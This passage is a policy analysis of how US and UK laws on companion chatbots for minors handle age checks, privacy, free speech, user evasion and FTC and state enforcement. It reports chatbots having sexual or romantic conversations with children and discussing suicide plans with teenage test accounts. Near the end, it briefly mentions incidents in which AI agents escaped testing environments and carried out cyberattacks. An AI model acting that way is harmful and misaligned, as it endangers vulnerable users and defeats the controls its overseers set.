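The law's requirements don't conflict in any of these cases, so it is workable as written. The age check determines how users are treated when the operator doesn't know their ages. The actual-knowledge definition matters mainly in the third case, where it prevents an operator from relying on a passed check after learning the user's real age. It also protects an operator that made a proper check in good faith and was deceived.

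The second condition has a drafting flaw. Since a covered minor is someone the operator knows to be a minor, Bramble could claim to have determined that a user is not a covered minor by confirming that it knows nothing about her. Replacing "covered minor" with "minor" would have avoided the problem. Another section defeats the argument anyway, because it requires an operator to use a reasonable method to determine the user's "minor or adult status" until the state has rules on age checks in effect.

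The Council's claim that the check will affect nearly everyone is better supported. An operator could skip the check by offering none of the restricted features, much as an operator in California can protect every user, but those features include flattery and personal opinions, which are hard to remove from a general assistant. The Council cited SB 243 as a better model because its duties toward children depended on actual knowledge, but California has since voted to delete those duties.

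New York also sets minimum standards for the age check. Without state rules, an operator may accept a user's word that she is a minor, but not that she is an adult. It must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. A company that hopes to use California's signal nationwide could run into trouble, because an adult who sets up her own phone has only declared her age, and an "18 and over" signal based on that declaration might not satisfy New York.

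### Privacy and the burden on adults

The Business Council warned that New York's age check would make operators collect sensitive data about adults as well as children. The law allows operators to use the data only to determine age and requires them to delete it immediately after the attempt, unless another law requires keeping it. Deletion reduces the damage from a later breach, but users still have to trust the company with a face scan or document.

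AB 1043 requires much less information, since the developer receives an age bracket. The developer may not share it for unrelated purposes. EFF dropped its opposition to AB 1856 after changes that included an exemption for open-source operating systems, but still considers the underlying law a threat to anonymity, privacy and security. One drawback is that AB 1043 requires app developers generally to request an age signal, so the maker of a torch app will learn that a user is under 13 when it had no reason to know.

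*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, proposes an alternative in which parents could choose to put a "child flag" on a device. Only apps and sites with age-restricted content would have to check for it. Adult users would not have to do anything, and far fewer companies would learn anyone's age. But a child whose parents never found the setting would look the same as an adult. Under AB 1043, everyone who sets up a device is at least asked for the user's age, which should reach more of the families who don't look for parental controls.

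The burden on adults also depends on what happens to someone who declines an age check. Under the GUARD Act, that person would lose access altogether. If the provider instead offers a version without memory or emotional check-ins, they can still ask questions anonymously. The second arrangement seems much easier to justify, because it requires proof of age mainly from people who want the features that worried legislators.

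Age checks also create a problem under COPPA, because a company may have to collect a child's photograph to find out that she is under 13 before it can ask her parent for consent. In February 2026 the FTC said in a policy statement that it would not bring COPPA cases against general-audience and mixed-audience services for such collection if they use the data only to determine age, delete it promptly, keep it secure, give clear notice and choose a method likely to be reasonably accurate.

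This removes one good excuse for not checking age. A company must still get parental consent once the check finds a child under 13, and the change doesn't bind state attorneys general, who also enforce COPPA. So an operator that wants to avoid the duties that come with knowing a user is a child still has the same reason not to check.

### Free speech

EFF also objects to AB 1043 on free-speech grounds. A developer that learns from the signal that a user is a minor could become liable under other laws, and EFF expects cautious companies to censor more than they have to. A company might, for instance, stop its chatbot from discussing sexual health with any 16-year-old. Legislators can reduce this risk by narrowly defining what a company must do once it knows a user is a minor. Under SB 1119, for example, the rules on harmful outputs do not prevent a chatbot from giving a child age-appropriate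 information about abuse, neglect, bullying or other unsafe circumstances.

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the leading case on age checks, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law by 6 to 3 in June 2025. The law required websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that a state's power to keep such material from minors includes the power to require proof of age, and that the burden on adults is incidental. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether a law serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, because adults have a right to view the material.

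The decision strongly supports an age check before a chatbot engages in sexual role play. It gives less support to a check before a chatbot offers an opinion on an essay, because minors have a right to hear opinions. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, a 2011 case on violent video games, the Court said that states have no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter. New York's list of restricted features includes both sexual material and ordinary conversation, so a court could uphold the check for some features and strike it down for others.

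Later rulings have been mixed. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a law requiring age checks and parental consent on social media while a challenge continued, although Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. The next month, the Ninth Circuit left most of California's law on addictive feeds in force but declined to rule on its age-check provision because it considered the challenge premature. SB 1119's fallback borrows that provision. In December 2025 a federal judge in Texas blocked the state's app store law, comparing it to making bookstores check every customer's age at the door, and Texas appealed.

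States could answer that companion laws regulate how a product behaves, not what anyone may say. The lawsuit over the 14-year-old who died after using Character.ai gives them some support. In May 2025 the judge said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. But she also let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, and an adult who refuses an age check could rely on that right.

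No court appears to have ruled on the age provisions of a companion chatbot law, and the main provisions do not take effect until 2027. California's signal is probably easier to defend in court than New York's check, because it only asks an adult for one unverified answer when setting up a device. But because the answer is unverified, a parent or teenager can enter the wrong age.

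## How well age checks work and how often users get past them

Many parents knew that their children gave false ages to join Facebook, and often helped them do it, long before California decided to ask parents for their children's ages. *Why parents help their children lie to Facebook about age* (boyd, Hargittai and colleagues, 2011) reports this finding from a survey of 1,007 American parents and guardians of children aged 10 to 14. Facebook's minimum age was 13, but 55% of 12-year-olds, 32% of 11-year-olds and 19% of 10-year-olds had accounts, according to a summary by Stanford CIS (2011), a research centre at Stanford's law school.

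boyd and colleagues concluded that COPPA had undermined parents' ability to make choices for their children, because companies responded to it by shutting children out. California's device signal depends on the same parents. A mother who thinks her 12-year-old is ready for a chatbot has the same reason to enter a false age.

### Who supplies the age

| Method | Who supplies the age | Who gains from a false answer | How errors arise |
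|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared birth date | The user | A child who wants access, and a provider that wants her as a user | Lies and careless entries |
| Prediction from behaviour | The provider's own software | A provider that would rather treat her as an adult | Too little data, shared accounts, adults who behave like teenagers |
| Facial estimation | Software, usually another company's, working from a photo | A child who passes for an adult | People look older or younger than they are, and photos vary |
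| Document or payment check | A government, bank or card company | A child who can use an adult's document or card | Borrowed or forged documents, adults who have none |
| Device signal | Whoever set up the device | A child, or a parent who finds the limits too strict | False entries, shared and second-hand devices |

A user can get past an age check by giving false information, fooling the software, or having an adult complete it for her. She can also avoid the check by appearing to be somewhere the law doesn't apply or by switching to a service that doesn't check ages.

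Stronger evidence of age usually exposes more about the user. The *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, describes a breach at a contractor for the chat service Discord that may have exposed about 70,000 users' identity photos. The contractor had used the photos to review appeals about age. Many services chose facial age estimation partly because it needs no document and the company can delete the photo as soon as it has an estimate.

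### Face estimates and the choice of threshold

The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) independently tests software that estimates age from faces. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes tests on about eleven million photos from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. In the August 2025 edition, the algorithms' average error ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years on immigration office photos of people aged 18 to 24.

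Software with errors that large can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. Services can allow for this by setting a challenge age above the legal age. With a challenge age of 25, the service accepts anyone whose estimated age is 25 or over and asks everyone else for another form of proof.

The next table shows what would happen if all of Bramble's 60,000 minors and 540,000 adults scanned their own faces. It uses the error rates that Hanaoka and colleagues measured for the newest of three algorithms from Yoti, a British age-check company.

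| Challenge age | Minors accepted as adults | Adults asked for more proof |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2,880 (4.8%) | 28,620 (5.3%) |
| 25 | 960 (1.6%) | 49,680 (9.2%) |
| 28 | 240 (0.4%) | 82,080 (15.2%) |
| 31 | 60 (0.1%) | 116,640 (21.6%) |

Raising the challenge age from 22 to 25 stops another 1,920 minors and sends another 21,060 adults to a second check, or about 11 adults for each minor. Raising it from 28 to 31 stops only 180 more minors and sends another 34,560 adults to a second check, or 192 for each minor. The increase to 31 might be worth it for sexual role play, but it is much harder to justify for a feature that remembers earlier conversations.

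Bramble's actual results would probably be worse, because NIST's adult rate weights every age from 18 to 71 equally and companion apps may attract younger adults. The same algorithm estimated that only about 24% of 20-year-olds were 25 or over, so roughly three in four would need a second check. Older teenagers are also the hardest minors to screen out. At a challenge age of 25, the algorithm accepted 6.7% of 17-year-olds but only 1% of 14-year-olds.

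Errors also differ by sex and place of birth. Among 17-year-olds born in East Asia, the algorithm accepted about 12% of girls and 2% of boys. Error rates vary even more between algorithms. On the same measure as the table, the best algorithms accepted 0.3% of minors at a challenge age of 25, and the worst accepted 29%. A law that merely permits facial estimation would let Bramble's operator pick software that accepts nearly a hundred times as many minors as the best. The operator would have some reason to do so, because the worst algorithm also sent fewer adults to a second check.

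NIST did not test whether people could fool the software with disguises or cosmetics. Officials took the test photos, so a dimly lit selfie would probably produce larger errors. Estimates also vary between photos of the same person. When NIST ran the algorithms on 1,991 daily self-portraits by one artist, the error typically varied by about two years or more, although his appearance changed slowly. A service that allows unlimited attempts therefore gives a 17-year-old more chances to pass as an adult.

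More recent software seems to be better. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that average errors and gaps between demographic groups were falling in the May 2026 results. The lowest rate of wrongly accepted minors at a challenge age of 25 was 1.7%, for an algorithm from Dermalog. NIST calculates this rate for several sets of photos and age groups, so it may not be comparable with the lower figure from 2025.

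Most of this evidence is about checking whether users are at least 18, but California's signal also separates users at 13 and 16. In a June letter to the British government, Griffiths (2026) wrote for Ofcom that checking for age 16 should be technically feasible, but with fewer methods than at 18. A 15-year-old rarely has a driving licence, and a credit card can show only that its holder is an adult.

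### False birth dates and predicted ages

Ofcom reported in *A third of children have false social media age of 18+* (2022) that a third of 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile had an adult age on it. By August 2024 the share was 22%, according to Biometric Update's *Kids are bypassing weak age assurance measure in droves*. Ofcom saw signs that services were verifying birth dates more often, which may explain part of the fall.

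Many of these children may never have claimed to be adults. If a 10-year-old joins Bramble by claiming to be 13, her recorded age will reach 18 when she is 15, and the app will start treating her as an adult unless the operator checks her age again.

There is no comparable figure for 2026. *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5*, an official statistics notice, announced that the next survey was cancelled because changes online had made its method unfeasible. In March, Ofcom told platforms with minimum ages to stop relying solely on the ages users state, according to Sharecast News (2026).

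Some platforms try to correct false birth dates by predicting age from behaviour. Ofcom examined four social media services that did this with their own software. It asked each service how many users were getting the protections meant for children, then compared the answers with Ofcom's own estimates of how many children used the service. Some services' figures were consistently lower, and Ofcom concluded that these services may have failed to detect a significant proportion of their child users. Part of the gap could be because Ofcom's estimates included logged-out visitors, while the services mostly counted accounts.

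Predicting a user's age also takes time because the software needs some activity to analyze. If Bramble needed a week of conversations to judge a new user's age, a 14-year-old who had claimed to be 20 could use the adult version for that week, unless the operator started every new user on the minors' version.

### Searches and browsing after US state laws

Evidence on how people react to age checks on websites comes mainly from pornography sites. Louisiana's age-check law took effect in January 2023, and more than 20 states followed. In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Ross, Musquera and Sanderson used Google Trends to study searches in those states. They used synthetic control, comparing each state with a mix of states that had no such law, weighted to match its searches before the law took effect.

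*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) found that three months after age-verification laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51%. Searches for a site that didn't comply had risen by 48.1%, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be somewhere else, had risen by 23.6%. The results held up when the researchers varied the statistical model. An earlier version of the paper explains that they had committed to their design in advance.

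The Phoenix Center, a think tank, found a larger immediate reaction in weekly data. Searches for "VPN" jumped by 47% in the week a law took effect and stayed high for about 20 weeks. But searches are only weak evidence of use, because someone may look up VPNs after reading about the law and never install one, and people who already have one don't need to search.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided this problem by studying individual people's browsing. They worked out what happened to every 100 hours that people had spent on top adult sites before the restrictions:

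| Hours | What happened to them |
|---|---|
| 50 | Stayed on sites that never restricted access |
| 30 | Continued on restricted sites through VPNs |
| 10 | Moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones |
| 10 | Stopped |

The restrictions directly affected 50 of the original 100 hours spent on adult sites. People kept 30 of those 50 hours by using a VPN and moved 10 to other adult sites, so total time fell by only 10%.

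This study provides little evidence about how well age checks stop children. Prominent sites such as Pornhub responded to the laws by blocking everyone in the state, even adults willing to prove their age, and the results don't separate minors from adults. They do show how much less effective a rule is when people can easily find an unrestricted substitute. Teenagers who want a companion chatbot can probably find an unrestricted one too, but a girl who has talked to the same character for months may not accept a replacement.

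### The UK since July 2025

Since July 25, 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required services that allow pornography and certain other harmful material to use highly effective age checks to keep children away from it. In the second half of that year, 32 services that Ofcom studied completed more than 69 million age checks, up from 3 million in the previous six months.

Ofcom tracked the devices of a panel of 8- to 14-year-olds between October 2025 and March 2026. In a month, 8% visited a pornography site, but half of those children visited only sites with age checks. Of the visits, 87% lasted less than 30 seconds, which is too short to suggest much viewing. The tracker could not detect whether a child had passed a check, so visit length is only indirect evidence of that.

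Five of the children who visited pornography sites had also done so in a study before the law took effect. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8. However, one 14-year-old boy who had previously visited only Pornhub later visited 25 different sites, and Ofcom thought he was probably looking for one without an age check. Five children are far too few for a national estimate, but their records fit the wider pattern in the panel, where almost half of the sites visited had no age check.

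VPN use rose sharply when the duties began. Ofcom estimates that the UK now has 2.2 million daily users of VPN apps, up from 1.2 million before. The timing suggests that age checks caused much of the increase, and because the increase has lasted, it probably reflects more than brief curiosity. But the figure doesn't show how many of the new users are children or what they use a VPN for. Some may be adults who don't want to scan their faces to visit a pornography site.

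In a March 2026 survey, a quarter of British 11- to 17-year-olds said they had used a VPN in the previous six months, but only 5% of all those surveyed said they had used one to reach content or features meant for older people. On those answers, about one in five young VPN users had used one to get around an age limit. The true share could be higher, since some children won't admit this to a researcher. Children also get past age checks without VPNs. Ofcom cites research by the charity Internet Matters in which only 7% of children who said they had bypassed a check had used a VPN to do it.

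VPNs also distort the traffic figures. A British adult who connects through a server in the Netherlands may no longer be counted in a site's UK audience, even while watching as much as before. The sharp fall in visits to sites with age checks therefore probably overstates how much viewing fell.

The results for social media were less encouraging. Shortly before the duties began, 70% of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks, compared with 73% in late 2025. Age checks can't achieve much on these services unless the platform also recognises harmful posts and keeps them out of children's feeds. Similarly, a chatbot company that knows a user is 14 protects her only if its bot then behaves differently.

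### What Character.ai, OpenAI and Meta built

Character.ai made the most drastic change, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25 and limit it to two hours a day until then. It replaced those chats with more structured features, including Stories, in which teenagers pick characters and a genre, then make choices as the plot unfolds. The company also introduced its own age-prediction model, backed by outside identity checks.

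No statute required Character.ai to end these chats. Families had sued, regulators were asking questions, and senators had introduced the GUARD Act the day before the announcement. Lawsuits and publicity seem to have mattered more than existing law, though the company may also have been preparing for a ban.

The redesign made a real difference for teenagers the company identified, because a story with set choices leaves much less room for a private relationship. An earlier test suggests what the redesign removed. Two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, logged 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of conversation on accounts registered to children, about one every five minutes. The test doesn't show how many teenagers stayed in the adult version after the redesign.

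OpenAI kept open-ended chat for teenagers but restricted what ChatGPT would say to them. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 20, 2026) announced software that predicts which consumer ChatGPT accounts belong to under-18s. The software uses signals such as the hours when someone uses ChatGPT, the age of the account and the age given at sign-up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*. If the software flags an account as likely to be a minor's, ChatGPT blocks sexual role play, graphic violence, depictions of self-harm and content about extreme beauty standards, among other things.

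Age prediction substantively limited teenagers' access to the blocked material, but a 15-year-old could still confide in the bot every evening. It also gave OpenAI more information about users' ages, which a company trying to avoid that knowledge would not want. Neither of the companion laws then in force required age prediction. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, noted that OpenAI had faced seven lawsuits over psychological harm in 2025. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for the change. It planned to give adults some of the content it had previously restricted, and first needed to tell them apart from teenagers.

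The public evidence on accuracy consists mostly of complaints from adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults who were placed in the teenage version and might have to provide an official ID or a selfie video to get out. These reports don't show the error rate, and they are likely to miss the more dangerous mistake of placing a minor in the adult version, because a 15-year-old, unlike a misclassified adult, has no reason to complain.

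Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have published an error rate for its age-prediction system. An outside test would be difficult because a new account has no history from which to predict an age. Researchers would need volunteers of known ages to share how OpenAI had classified their existing accounts.

In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta then restricted the topics its bots would discuss with teenagers and limited which AI characters they could use. In January 2026, shortly before a trial in New Mexico over child safety on its platforms, the company said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide while it built a new version with parental controls. The suspension covered users who had given a teenage birth date and those its software identified as likely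 teenagers.

Removing the characters was a substantive change, but it did not by itself fix problems in Meta's general assistant, which remained available to teenagers. In August 2025 Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had reported that the assistant discussed plans for suicide with test accounts registered to teenagers. Meta said it was changing how it trained its bots, so that result describes an earlier version.

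A VPN doesn't help a teenager much in getting around changes that a company applies everywhere, as Character.ai and Meta did. It helps more if the company offers a protected version only in the states that require one. Bramble's operator could choose that cheaper arrangement, and a teenager in Denver could then get the unprotected version by using a VPN to appear to be in Texas.

### Evasion by users and tolerance by providers

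Suppose a 16-year-old gets her older brother to pass Bramble's face check for her. She has evaded the check, and the operator may have done nothing wrong. But if she then tells the bot about her tenth-grade chemistry test and the operator leaves her in the adult version, the operator is tolerating the evasion.

Legislators can make evasion harder by requiring age checks to include a challenge age, a limit on repeated attempts and liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. These measures would not stop a brother from helping a teenager pass, but they would stop many attempts that teenagers make alone. Punishing teenagers for evasion would be a poor alternative, since it would give them another reason not to tell anyone if a chatbot frightened them.

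Rules meant to stop operators from tolerating underage users have to apply after a user has passed the age check. A law could require an operator to reconsider a user's age when the user contradicts it, as New York's does once the operator actually knows that the user is a minor. A regulator could also test whether an operator's age settings make sense for its overall audience.

Ofcom found that 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds who used the internet visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps in December 2025, the same share as in May, before the duties began. The samples were small, at 193 and 118 teenagers. All four dating services that Ofcom examined used facial age estimation, and two had no liveness detection. Of the users who had passed a check, the services later identified fewer than 0.04% as under 18.

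The teenagers' visits suggest that the percentage was tiny because the services caught few of those who got through, though it could also mean that the checks worked. After Ofcom contacted the companies, they began adding challenge ages and liveness detection.

Ofcom's comparison of child accounts with outside estimates could work for chatbots too. Suppose a reliable survey finds that 60,000 minors use Bramble through accounts, but the operator gives only 20,000 accounts the minors' version. A face check that wrongly accepts 1.6% of minors would miss about 1,000, so its errors can't explain the other 39,000. The regulator could require the operator to explain the gap without identifying any child. Under COPPA, by contrast, evidence about a whole audience may not be enough to prove actual knowledge.

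Operators can't easily use the price of age checks as an excuse. The typical service in Ofcom's sample paid about £0.06 per check, so one check for each of Bramble's 600,000 users would cost about £36,000. Setup often adds tens of thousands of pounds, which could burden a very small company.

Losing users can cost much more. Pornography sites that added checks saw their traffic fall sharply, while 10 of the 17 sites without checks that Ofcom analysed gained visitors, including one that went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. If Bramble's competitors don't check ages, its operator has a strong reason to choose a weak method or ignore signs that it has failed. Ofcom has responded by investigating the providers of 88 adult services, and 73% of those services have since added checks or blocked British users. Enforcement also protects the companies that comply, because their users have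 fewer services without checks to switch to.

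## FTC unfairness and deception cases and other backstops

An operator that redesigns its app to fall outside every chatbot statute must still obey general consumer law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It applies to nearly every company that sells to the public, apart from a few groups such as banks. It has no definition of a companion chatbot that a company could design around.

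### What the FTC has to prove

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), filed against the maker of the messaging app Sendit, sets out the tests for unfairness and deception. A company deceives consumers if it misrepresents a material fact, meaning one likely to affect what people do, or misleads them by leaving one out. Under the FTC's 1983 policy on deception, the agency considers how a reasonable member of the target audience would understand a claim, so it reads an advertisement aimed at children as a child would.

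A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

Neither the unfairness test nor the deception test requires the FTC to show that the product is a companion chatbot, that the user has an account or that the company knew the user's age. Age can still matter as evidence, because an adult may see through a manipulative message that a 12-year-old would believe.

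| Version of Bramble | Deceptive? | Unfair? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off, described truthfully | No | Only if what remains causes substantial injury |
| Memory "off", but the operator secretly keeps a profile | Yes | Possibly |
| Logged-out chat, falsely advertised as "safe for teens" | Yes | Possibly |
| Logged-out chat, no safety claims | Probably not | Only if the chat causes substantial injury |

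Deception law therefore works well against concealment but badly against a formal redesign that the operator describes honestly. To challenge such a redesign, the FTC would usually need to prove unfairness, which is harder. Under its 1980 unfairness policy, financial loss and risks to health or safety count as substantial injury, but emotional harm alone ordinarily does not. A teenager's hospital stay after a chatbot encouraged her to hurt herself would probably qualify, but her growing preference for the chatbot over her classmates might not.

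The penalties for a first violation are also limited. Congress generally allows fines under Section 5 only when a company has broken an FTC rule or an earlier order. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency also can't use its quickest route to court to recover customers' money. If Bramble broke no other law, its first unfairness case might end with an order to change the app and no fine. This makes F, the penalty for ignoring the law in the opening cost comparison, close to zero the first time.

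### NGL and Sendit

The FTC's closest cases concern two apps that collected anonymous messages for teenagers from their social media followers. According to the FTC, one of them, NGL, had attracted little interest when it began sending users computer-generated messages in 2022 that appeared to come from real people, such as "I know what you did." Users could subscribe for up to $9.99 a week to find out who had written a message, but got only hints such as the sender's type of phone. NGL also promoted the app as a "safe space for teens" and claimed, falsely according to the complaint, that AI filtered out bullying.

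In July 2024, NGL and two of its founders agreed to pay $4.5 million for refunds and a $500,000 penalty to the Los Angeles District Attorney's Office, which had sued alongside the FTC. The proposed order, which needed a court's approval, barred them from offering anonymous messaging apps to anyone under 18, a ban that COPPA could not have imposed for teenagers. The order also required an age screen for both new and existing users, though the screen excludes only people who admit to being under 18.

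Most of the claims against NGL concerned false statements or undisclosed charges, but a broader one alleged that NGL acted unfairly by marketing the app to children and teenagers while knowing that anonymous messaging apps cause them substantial injury. The law firm Perkins Coie describes the alleged injury as cyberbullying and exposure to sexually explicit and other harmful content. The same argument could apply to a companion app whose operator knows it harms some teenagers, even if the operator has never lied about it.

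The FTC approved the case against NGL 5-0, but two commissioners limited their support for the unfairness claim. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024), joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, called the theory behind it novel. He agreed that NGL had acted unfairly because it sent distressing fake messages to minors to sell subscriptions. But he argued that marketing anonymous messaging to teenagers is not always unfair, because minors have free-speech rights and anonymity can help a teenager in trouble ask for help. A companion company could make a similar argument for letting teenagers chat without giving their names.

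The 2025 case against Sendit's maker, Iconic Hearts, and its founder, Hunter Rice, used a narrower theory. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the company sent about 279 million fake messages between early 2021 and late 2024, chosen from a list of more than 175. Some were sexual, and one began "Would it be crazy if I missed you". Users paid $8.99 or $9.99 a week to learn who had sent the messages. The complaint bases its unfairness claim on the financial losses the messages allegedly caused children, teenagers and the parents whose cards they used, rather than on loneliness or bullying.

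Iconic Hearts asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the FTC had borrowed its allegations from the NGL case without facts to support them (MLex's *Sendit messaging app moves to dismiss US FTC's COPPA lawsuit* (2026)). The court denied the motion on April 13, 2026, and the company filed its answer on May 7, according to the FTC's *Litigation Status Report* (2026). Courts assume the allegations are true when deciding such motions, so the ruling does not establish what the company did. The government is seeking an injunction, money for consumers and civil penalties.

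COPPA makes the possible penalty large. In 2022, more than 116,000 Sendit users gave ages under 13, and the maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. At one violation per child, the total could reach about $6.2 billion, presumably far more than the company could pay. If Sendit had never asked for birth dates, the COPPA claim would have been much weaker, but the FTC could still have brought the claims about fake messages.

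Both cases differ from one against a companion app because NGL and Sendit users thought a person had written to them, while Bramble's users know they are talking to software. If the bot told a 13-year-old that it had missed her, the operator would deny misleading anyone. The FTC could reply that a child may believe the bot has feelings, but it doesn't appear to have tested that argument in court. The FTC would have a stronger unfairness case if the bot stopped in the middle of an emotional conversation and demanded $9.99 to continue, because it could point to a financial injury like the one in the Sendit case.

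### Snap's chatbot and the federal inquiries

In January 2025, the FTC referred a complaint to the Justice Department about My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat, alleging risks and harms to young users (FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2025)). The complaint isn't public, so outsiders can't tell which features it challenged. Snap replied that the agency "lacks concrete evidence", according to Reuters' *US FTC refers complaint about Snapchat use of AI chatbot* (2025).

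Snap's My AI is an embedded chatbot of the kind that several state laws exempt. The FTC began investigating it while checking whether Snap was complying with a 2014 settlement over an earlier Section 5 case, so an old order can give the agency a way to examine a new product. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025) explains that the FTC must refer a case to the Justice Department when a company has violated a settlement or when the agency wants civil penalties.

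The three Democratic commissioners voted to refer the complaint about Snap's AI chatbot to the Justice Department. In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson argued that the complaint misread Section 5 and was "in direct conflict" with the First Amendment. He became chairman four days later. Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter later asked publicly what had happened to the complaint, as reported in *FTC commissioner questions status of Snap AI chatbot complaint*. The Justice Department does not appear to have filed it.

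In September 2025, Ferguson's FTC opened an inquiry into chatbots and children, ordering seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm to young users. Lennett (2025), in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*, lists the companies as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, and notes that the FTC can use such orders for broad studies without a specific enforcement case. The companies had 45 days to respond, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*. The FTC does not appear to have published any findings.

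The inquiry covered general assistants and social networks as well as companion apps, and the FTC didn't first have to show that any company met a state's definition. It could be especially useful for learning facts that are hard to see from outside, such as what a company knows about its users' ages. But legislators and parents can't use the answers until the FTC publishes something.

A second federal investigation, into whether AI companies had put consumers at risk, began in the summer of 2026. The FTC confirmed it to CBS News on September 30 (*FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that neither CBS nor ABC identified the specific conduct involved. The investigation followed incidents in which AI agents escaped testing environments and carried out cyberattacks,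 so it may have little to do with companionship. By early December the FTC did not appear to have sued any company over a companion chatbot.

### Suits by states and families

States have been more willing to sue. Most have their own laws against unfair or deceptive business practices, and many of those laws allow fines for a first violation. That may explain why NGL's penalty went to a local prosecutor.

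In January 2026 Kentucky, which has no companion chatbot law, sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.ai, under the state's consumer protection and privacy laws. Kentucky alleged that the company had exposed children to sexual content and encouragement to self-harm while presenting its product as safe. A state can therefore bring a case without a chatbot statute, but the court does not appear to have ruled yet on whether the company broke the law.

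In October, eight states sued OpenAI, seeking both penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026)). Florida's attorney general has gone further, asking a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. If Florida succeeded, the court order would hold ChatGPT, a general assistant, to a stricter rule than most companion statutes impose on anyone.

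Court orders matter even when a company has already changed its product. Character Technologies entered bankruptcy in October 2026, and 40 attorneys general asked that any sale include protections for users. They had found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They also warned that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction, subject to court approval. Without a court order or an applicable statute, the new owner could restore open-ended chat for teenagers.

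Bankruptcy also normally triggers an automatic pause in private suits. A state can usually keep seeking an order that protects the public, but it has to collect any money through the bankruptcy case.

Families rely mainly on product liability, the law on injuries from defective products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died after using Character.ai claimed that the app was defectively designed and that the company had failed to warn of its dangers. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed but dismissed the claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She treated the app as a product for claims about alleged flaws in its design, such as the failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

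This approach weakens the incentive under COPPA not to ask users' ages, because a family can argue in a product liability suit that failing to ask is a defect. Product liability also has no exemption for a companion chatbot inside a diary app.

The parties agreed to settle *Garcia* in January 2026, before a trial or an appeal could test the judge's reasoning. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms. These settlements compensate families and give other companies a reason to be careful, but they set no binding precedent. A family that sues must also show that the chatbot's design caused the injury, which is difficult when a teenager was already depressed. A suit is hardly practical when the only harm is that someone spent a year of evenings alone with an app.

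### Rulemaking and anti-avoidance clauses

Legislators can prepare for redesigns by letting officials update a statute's restrictions. New York's attorney general, for example, can add restricted features by regulation, which helps because operators can change an app faster than legislators can amend a law. But a regulation still takes time, and Bramble's operator could replace its counter of days as "friends" with something else while officials were writing a rule about counters. A regulation that described the purpose, such as rewarding a child for returning to a simulated friend, would be harder to avoid than one that described the counter.

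Colorado's draft rules, which were not yet final in early September 2026, implement an existing statute. They could therefore settle whether asking for a birth date counts as estimating age, but they could not remove an exemption the legislature wrote into the statute.

Some clauses target avoidance. California's consumer privacy law requires courts to disregard intermediate steps that a business took as part of a single plan to avoid the law, such as passing data through a third party so that a sale doesn't look like one. New York's 2026 chatbot law has a clause with a similar aim for companies that arrange their corporate structure to avoid liability. Both clauses work better against legal arrangements than against changes to the product. If Bramble removes its registration screen, a court has no intermediate step to disregard, because the users don't have accounts.

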